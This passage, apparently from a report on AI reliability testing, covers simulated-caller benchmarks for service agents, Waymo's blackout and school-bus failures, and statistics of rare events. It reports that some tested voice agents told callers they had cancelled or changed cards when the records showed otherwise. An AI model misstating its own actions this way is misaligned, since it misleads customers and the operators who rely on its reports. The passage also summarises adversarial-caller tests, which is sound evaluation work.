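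## Testing service agents with simulated callers

Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed testing medical chatbots in multi-turn conversations with scripted patient replies. Researchers already test customer-service agents in a similar way, except that a language model plays the customer and improvises the wording. A company can run thousands of these calls before the public calls, and can repeat the same one many times to find out whether a failure happens every time or only sometimes.

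### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in two imaginary businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each business has a written policy, a database of customers and their orders or bookings, and software tools the agent can use to read or change the database. GPT-4 plays the simulated customer and has instructions that the agent never sees.

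In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent passes if its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 and the return of the bottle is the only change to the database, regardless of how the rest of the conversation goes.

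This check is quick and does not depend on a grader's opinion. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it processed the return without the customer consent that the policy requires.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, and errors in the test partly explain the low airline score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a later check that found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose for all the models they tested.

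Several newer tests extend the design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in a technical-support call. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which gives the customers different personalities and has 218 tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and telehealth. τ-Voice runs the tasks in live speech, where both sides can talk at once. VAmoS Bench, the bank-card test by Meyer and colleagues, compares complete voice agents over simulated phone calls. The best agent completed 71.0% of its calls in July 2026.

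### Random and systematic failures

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Programmers already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of some code and keep the one that works, but a caller can't choose among several attempts by the agent.

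To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and average this quantity over the tasks:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds on 9 of 10 attempts at a task and k is 8. Of the 45 ways to choose eight attempts, nine leave out the failure, so the estimate for that task is 9 / 45, or 20%.

Two hypothetical agents can have the same average success of 90% and very different values of pass^k:

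| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds nine times in ten | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed and one always fails | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent fails at random, and each attempt is independent, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Only one caller in 10,000 would have four failed calls in a row. The second agent's failures are systematic, like those the patient encountered when ringing Emma four times.

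The second agent has a much higher pass^8, but it is much worse for people with unusual requests. A high pass^8 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle the long tail. The pass@8 in the last column is more useful here, because a value of 90% means that one task in ten failed all eight attempts.

Real agents fall between the two. If average success is p, pass^k ranges from p^k, when every task is equally hard, to p, when every failure is systematic. For GPT-4o on the shop tasks, those limits at k = 8 were about 2% and 61%, and the measured value was about 25%. Some tasks were much harder than others, but many failures were still due to chance. A task with a wrong answer key also fails every time, so someone has to check the systematic failures before attributing them to the agent.

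### Repeating a task and varying it

τ-bench repeats each task with the same customer, the same order and the same goal. A business also needs to know whether an agent that can process one return can process all the others. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested this on office software, without any callers. Their agents carried out jobs such as ordering equipment and filing incident reports on ServiceNow, a platform for running a company's IT support.

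The test had 33 kinds of task with ten instances of each. The operation stayed the same within a kind, but the records and values changed. These are the results for agents that worked by typing commands:

| Model | Average success | Kinds where all ten instances succeeded | Kinds where at least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% | 96.9% |
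| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% | 97.0% |

The agents' averages differ by less than six points, but the share of kinds of task that an agent handled every time ranges from 9% to 46%. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent, but it never succeeded on about 15% of the kinds. The last column also shows how sales demonstrations can mislead, since Sonnet 4.6 could have produced one good example of almost any task.

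The type of work made a large difference. Agents handled all ten instances of 69.4% of the kinds of task that involved ordering from a catalogue, 55.0% of those that involved filling in a new form, and none of those that required reading or calculating a value shown on the screen.

Each instance ran only once, so a failure could reflect either a harder instance or an unlucky run. Running every instance several times would distinguish the two. If an instance fails on every run but the agent usually succeeds at that kind of task, the instance is probably an unusual case that the agent cannot handle.

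### Eleven voice agents and a lost bank card

In VAmoS Bench, each voice agent plays "Riley", who handles lost, stolen and replacement cards for a fictional bank. Meyer and colleagues ran 100 scenarios three times on each of 11 agents. The simulated caller has a goal, an accent and a manner of speaking. If Riley wrongly refuses a request, the caller can repeat it or demand escalation. Riley must confirm the caller's identity before revealing or changing anything. A language model then grades the call from the transcript and the record of what the agent did in the database.

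| Type of call | Scenarios | Calls completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: a cooperative caller and at most one change | 30 | 65.8% |
| Complex: several dependent steps, several cards or a change during the call | 38 | 52.2% |
| Adversarial: a caller who tries to get round the rules | 32 | 73.4% |

All 11 agents did worst on complex calls, and eight did best on adversarial ones. The right response to an adversarial caller is often to refuse, which takes fewer steps than replacing the correct card. Agents passed all 33 calls in which the caller posed as a branch manager to get past the checks, but only 13 of 33 in which the caller probed to find out which identity detail was wrong. A fraudster who learns that the address was wrong and the name was right is closer to passing the checks, even if the agent refuses to act on the account.

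The bank's policy also requires Riley to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. Agents passed 13 of 33 calls when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, but only one when the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze.

Each of the 11 agents made three attempts, and only one attempt succeeded, so ten agents failed every time. The failure was systematic and occurred in products from different companies. Six of the agents used the same language model, gpt-4.1-mini, so some correlated failures (failures that share a cause) were to be expected. The other five agents used models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, and at least four of them also failed all three attempts. A bank that changed suppliers because of this fault might well have found the same fault in the new product.

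However, all 33 calls came from one scenario. Meyer and colleagues did not check the grader against human judgments or give the same calls to bank employees, some of whom might also give in to an insistent customer.

The agents also failed about a third of the simple calls, so unusual cases cannot explain all of their failures. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because many platforms supported it, but a bank could use a stronger model.

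### What a transcript leaves out

Researchers who judge a call from its transcript alone can't tell whether the agent did what it announced. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 clear mismatches between an agent's words and its actions, about 2% of the failures they examined. In one, an agent told the caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the records contained an order and no cancellation.

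Checking the final state of the database doesn't show whether the agent read out private details before it confirmed the caller's identity. The check can also be too loose. Bechard and colleagues checked only that the requested record existed, so one agent passed after creating two problem reports when the task called for one. That agent would have failed under τ-bench, which requires the whole database to match the expected result.

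*Inquesto Score* (Baali and Raj, 2026) proposes a protocol that includes the sound of the call, which neither earlier kind of evidence does. The score is the percentage of calls in which the agent achieves the caller's goal without a serious failure. Serious failures include taking more than three seconds to reply and repeatedly talking over the caller, both measured from the audio.

In one test, 13 versions of a billing agent each handled 306 simulated calls, and the best scored 45%. Of the failed calls, 33% failed only because of audio problems that would not appear in a transcript. Without those problems, scores would have been 24 points higher on average. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on the transcripts, at 66%, but scored 26% on the full calls because most of them included a reply that took more than three seconds.

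Some of that delay came from the gateway that connected the researchers to the model, so the 26% score covers the model and the gateway together. Baali and Raj included the gateway's delay deliberately, because callers have to wait through any delay, whatever its source.

However, the ranking of the agents depends heavily on whether a three-second pause counts as a failure. The protocol grades failures by severity, and slow replies are at the lowest level that fails a call. Baali and Raj describe the ranking as stable if that level changes, but their results show otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 19% under the normal rule, near the bottom, and 65% when only the more severe failures counted, second only to Haiku.

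Scores depended heavily on how long the agent waited in silence before treating a request as finished. With one language model, the score was 24% with a wait of 0.4 seconds, 39% with 0.7 seconds and 45% with 1.1 seconds. The shorter waits led to more interruptions and more replies to half-finished requests. Even 1.1 seconds may be too short for callers with aphasia.

The protocol also reports separate scores for four groups of synthetic voices, male and female with American and British accents. Across 39 comparisons between a group and the reference voices, the largest gap was 15.3 points. With that many comparisons and only about 80 calls per group, the gap could be due to chance.

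### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

A model can become better on average without becoming more dependable. To measure the difference, Rabanser and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They proposed twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the result, the types of action, their order and the cost stay the same | Run each task five times |
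| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under these conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Have a language model review the record of each run |

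Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration by penalising the squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that reports 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

The overall reliability score is an average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

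The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to search the web and work with files. Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

The newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. But they still often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, which is worrying for a phone line, where callers word the same request differently.

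Agents can make slow progress on consistency while serving callers better, because of how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When a new model succeeds half the time on a task that the old one always failed, more callers get what they want, but consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

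Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy because, they argue, an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, since its operator can repair or block those tasks. This is right if the operator knows which tasks they are, but a perfectly consistent agent may be turning away the same callers every day without anyone noticing. Pass^k is a better guide than consistency to whether callers can rely on the agent, because it rises only if the agent succeeds more dependably.

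The researchers also consider the objection that reliability will improve without special effort as models get better. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their evidence covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each.

### Cases that the designers did not think of

The main objection to all these tests is that they contain only the unusual cases somebody thought to include. Meyer and colleagues used software to generate scenarios from the bank's policy, the agent's tools and a description of the job, and then reviewed them. If the policy omits a kind of request, a test built from it probably will too. Someone writing test calls from the Social Security bot's 74 stored answers would not have thought of John McGing's question.

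Automatic grading further narrows the range of simulated customers. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguity. Without that work, it would be unfair to grade the agent by checking the database. But the rewriting also removes customers who don't know what they want or change their minds halfway through.

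Simulated customers may be too orderly in other ways. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) repeats the criticism that they might not capture how unpredictable people are. The callers in the Inquesto test could be neutral, fast, hesitant or self-correcting, but none had dysarthria, and testers can add only the ways of speaking they know about.

Real complaints can supply test cases that designers might not think of. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used public exchanges between customers and companies on X, formerly Twitter, to build 2,500 scenarios in 184 categories. The scenarios cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. The simulated customer reveals the details gradually, and the agent has to ask for them. Agents often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong. They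 did much better when they had all the information from the start, so a test in which the customer explains everything in the first message would have missed this weakness.

The researchers still lost some of the strangeness of real complaints. The posts on X were short, so a reconstruction process filled in the missing background. The researchers then filtered 14,373 candidate cases for coherence, plausibility and other qualities, and picked the most realistic by hand. That filter might have removed a case like BT's caller who was trying to reach an Italian tax office on a nonexistent number. The collection also excluded people who gave up without complaining in public.

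Another approach is to test variations of known cases. Baali and Raj ran the same calls over a clean line, over a telephone line and with other voices in the background, and Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions and made tools fail. This works well for finding ordinary requests that fail under unusual conditions, such as Judith Butterfield's attempt to book an appointment. It doesn't help with unusual requests, because the variations keep the original requests.

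A program could also search for failures by generating thousands of scenarios, running the agent on them, and creating more variations of the ones that failed. It could find combinations that no designer had listed, such as a caller with two lost cards, a changed surname and a replacement already in the post. But each new scenario needs a correct answer to grade against. The errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks show how hard this is even when people write and check the tasks by hand. The search would collect faulty tasks along with real failures, because in both cases the agent appears to get the answer wrong.

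Searching for failures also can't establish how common they are. Random test calls can measure this, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 calls will probably not turn up in 3,300 test calls. Predicting failures that rare requires other methods.

An operator can estimate how much its list of scenarios leaves out by taking 1,000 recent calls at random and counting those that match no scenario. If 60 match none, the test provides no evidence about roughly 6% of calls, however well the agent scores, and those 60 are the obvious ones to add next. The sample has to include calls that the agent recorded as successes, or the test will also miss failures that nobody noticed.

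## Driverless taxis and the events that testing did not cover

Driverless cars have a much longer record than voice agents tested on a few thousand simulated calls. Taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. By the end of that year, Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta and blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco.

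### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's transport regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits until somebody answers. This cautious design works well if the answer comes in seconds.

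The lights began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation rule, which Waymo had adopted early in its deployment, had worked in smaller power cuts.

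Ordinary days were a poor guide to how many cars might need help at once. Suppose each of the 829 cars in a hypothetical fleet needs remote help 1% of the time, so about eight need it at once on average. If the cars' problems are independent, more than 20 will need help together less than 0.02% of the time, and a staff of 20 would almost always be enough. But if a blackout leaves a tenth of the fleet facing dark traffic signals, the failures are correlated, and 83 cars need help at once.

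The queue also gets worse the longer it lasts. If 20 requests arrive a minute and staff can answer 15, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last will wait ten minutes. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth, but it also blocks the road for the cars behind it. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may find it hard to clear such a blockage, since some cars have to move before others can.

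*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because ending new rides does not move cars that have already stopped. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline too. The same event had overloaded both the remote staff and the hotline that the city used to report stuck cars.

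Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. The company says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car, while the city counted at least four. The city thought its records were incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

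Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because each car did what Waymo had designed it to do, but the design relied on the company answering promptly, and it could not answer all the cars at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The city supervisors at the March hearing were not convinced that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The state regulator also asked for more information on rider safety during disruptions, which Waymo supplied in May (CPUC, 2026). The fixes should help in another power cut but are less certain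 to help in an earthquake, which could also damage roads and phone networks. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof for that case.

### Cars that passed school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

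NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had features that kept cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most cars had by mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to get out of the way. The fault appeared only when the existing features were combined with the new predictions.

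Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after the repair. According to the report, no collisions occurred, and 12 citations were linked to the fault, the last on 14 November.

The violations continued, and by 1 December the Austin school district had counted 20, up from 19 in its letter of 20 November. The letter had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January.

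The August release may not explain all the violations. Waymo connected 12 citations to it, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine by January, in a count that started in May, before the release, though Blad does not report when each one happened. Waymo's figure could also be lower because of different ways of counting.

A later case had a different cause, a remote employee's wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an employee in Michigan answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The November correction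 had changed the software's priorities, but it could not prevent this kind of human error.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than people, and that Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes him and puts Waymo's total at two dozen or more. At the old rate, human drivers would commit about 5,000 violations in half a school year, and 24 is about 0.5% of that. Waymo's cars would therefore be doing better than people only if they accounted for more than 0.5% of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. Peña's statement does not include that share, so these numbers are not enough to check his claim.

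On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

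### The crash record

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates.

Waymo employees described the method in a journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They divide crashes by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel, then compare that rate with a human crash rate based on police records from similar roads in the same cities. They raise the human rate to account for crashes that people do not report to the police.

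The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but it is too small to explain the result. If police records miss a third of injury crashes, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1.5, and an 80% reduction would be 70% without it. The choice of comparison is more debatable. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a driverless car can beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

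NPR mentions independent analyses in Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's claim. The two may not be fully separate, since Timothy B. Lee, who runs the newsletter, has also written for Ars Technica. Deaths are harder to assess than injuries. American drivers average about one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused about one over the distance Waymo had driven by mid-2025, which is too few for a useful comparison.

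The power cut and the school bus incidents have little effect on the crash rate, because it counts only crashes. It leaves out cars that illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone, and it leaves out the stalled car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, regardless of what happened to the patient. The comparison of crash rates is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in everyday traffic, but it does not measure how they behave in a blackout.

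### The rule of three

Even a perfect test record leaves room for rare failures, and a short calculation shows how much. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

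p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a voice agent that handles 3,000 test calls without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. On a line with 94 million calls a year, like Social Security's, that would be up to 94,000 failed calls. The bound is much weaker for unusual callers because the test includes fewer of them, as with a small subgroup in a medical test set. If only 30 of the 3,000 calls came from people with impaired speech, the failure rate for those callers could be nearly 10%.

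Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. A fleet that covers two million miles a week needs about two years and eight months.

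One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused the crash. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, since 1.96/√96 ≈ 0.2, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Less serious events are more common, so measuring their rates takes less driving, which is why Waymo can already compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. The human death rate is an average for all American roads, so it may be the wrong target for taxis that mostly use city streets.

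### Two arguments from 1993

Computer scientists had run into the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

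Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million. But the teams may find the same part of the problem hard. If the second version fails in just 1% of the hours in which the first one does, they fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot show that the failures are independent, because joint failures are so rare that confirming their rate would take as long as the original test.

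In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a failure-free record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ. They used Bayesian statistics, in which test results update an initial belief. If every value of λ is equally plausible at first, then after a time t₀ without failure

P(no failure in a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

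When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next year. It would need to have run for 999 years without failing to have a 99.9% chance of getting through one more.

Someone with strong reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a very simple design, can be more optimistic, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons and little from testing. Both papers disputed the claim that testing alone can demonstrate extremely low failure rates, though neither argued against testing itself.

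### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that all n trials involve the same system. Waymo's August release shows that a clean record may be weak evidence of safety after an update. A strict regulator would restart the count with each release. If one version runs for eight weeks at two million miles a week without a death, the upper bound is 3 deaths per 16 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. Restarting is too harsh because most of the software stays the same, but there is no formula for how much of the earlier record to count. The school bus fault came from old features that had previously caused no such trouble.

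Judging safety from test miles assumes that future driving will resemble the test. Miles on dry streets tell us very little about how a car will handle floods. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo issued another recall in June because its cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to an NHTSA notice. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

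The construction problem came back in November, when three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the incidents had come after corrective action for similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

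Finally, the trials have to be independent. Three cars with the same software at the same road closure are closer to one trial than to three. Likewise, the 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed look like an impressive sample, but all of them belonged to one power cut. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if outcomes within the same event are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same:

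effective number of trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between crossings, ρ, were only 0.1, the 7,000 crossings would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The true value of ρ is unknown, but even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size.

Remote staff can clear one stalled taxi in a minute on an ordinary evening, but a few dozen stalled at once can close several streets and tie up the staff who would have cleared them. A test that sends out one car at a time cannot reveal this problem, however many miles it covers.

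### Simulation and difficult tests

Developers can reply that they do not have to wait for rare events to happen on the road, because a simulator can run far more miles than a fleet can drive and include a blackout in every one of them. But the results depend on how accurately the simulator models real conditions. A simulated school bus test would have missed the January case unless somebody had thought to include a remote employee who gives a wrong answer.

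The blackout would have been easier to simulate than most driving, since the important part was a queue for remote staff. A planner with estimates of the number of cars, dark signals and remote staff could have predicted the overload without simulating any driving. The blackout was also foreseeable. San Francisco's agencies wrote that everyone knows such disasters will happen, whether companies call them long-tail events or "novel challenges".

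A driverless Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. In its defense, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that its model of human driving predicted a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. This comparison is a fair test of reaction time, but it does not show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles an hour with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are supposed to behave around schools at such times.

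Staged tests can greatly reduce the driving needed to show that failures are rare. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 100,000 miles. If it handles 3,000 staged encounters without a failure, its failure rate is at most about one in 1,000 encounters, or one per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would take 300 million miles to support the same bound.

Staged tests work only if someone knows that school buses are a problem and the staged buses resemble real ones in the ways that matter. After the violations, Waymo seems to have worked on making the staged buses more like real ones. It met with the Austin school district in December 2025 to review the collection of data on bus light patterns and conditions, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026).

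### Near misses and gradual release

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo's own monitoring detected a car moving off too early beside a school bus on 22 September 2025, three days before the first related citation. There had also been a warning about the emergency hotline. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

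It is much harder to estimate injury rates from near misses. Waymo stressed that none of the school bus violations had led to a collision. But by the rule of three, 24 passes without hitting a child are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 12% per pass. The true risk was probably far lower because the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians, but 24 passes are too few to establish that the risk was this low.

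Outsiders also need access to the data. Waymo at first claimed that its count of stopped cars was confidential, but later published the total. San Francisco still could not see where each stop happened or how long it lasted, so it could not tell which stops had blocked a fire station or a bus route.

In a gradual release, a company puts new software on a few cars first to limit the damage a fault can do before somebody notices it. This works best for faults that appear quickly. If a serious failure happens once in ten million miles, and the 5% of a fleet testing the new version drives a total of 100,000 miles a week, the first failure will take about 100 weeks on average, which is longer than most companies would wait between updates.

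A small fleet also cannot overload its remote staff the way a large one can. Waymo expanded over several years, and its confirmation rule worked in every smaller power cut before it failed in this one. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that the company plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to rehearse them with the city before the next disaster.

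## ChatGPT and conversations that are rare but numerous

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, serves far more people than even a fleet of 20,000 driverless taxis would. It had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Zeff (2025) in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That month, OpenAI estimated the share of users who write about suicide and the share who seem to be losing touch with reality, and each was a small fraction of 1%.

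### What the percentages mean in people

The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Multiplying them by 800 million gives these weekly numbers:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
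| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. The share of messages about suicide also includes implicit signs, which the share of users leaves out.

If ChatGPT replied badly to every message that showed signs of psychosis or mania and well to every other message, 99.99% of its replies would still be good.

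The numbers of people are much less certain than they look, because OpenAI has to detect rare conversations among a huge number of ordinary ones. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If π is the true share of users in crisis, r is the share of them that the system catches, and f is the share of other users it flags by mistake, then

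share flagged = r × π + f × (1 − π)

Suppose a system flags 0.15% of users. If it catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, the true share in crisis is about 0.06%, or roughly 440,000 people. If it never raises a false alarm but misses half the people in crisis, the true share is 0.3%, or 2.4 million. In its post, OpenAI gives neither error rate and warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. The estimates are also based on what people choose to write, not on diagnoses, so they leave out anyone who never mentions suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

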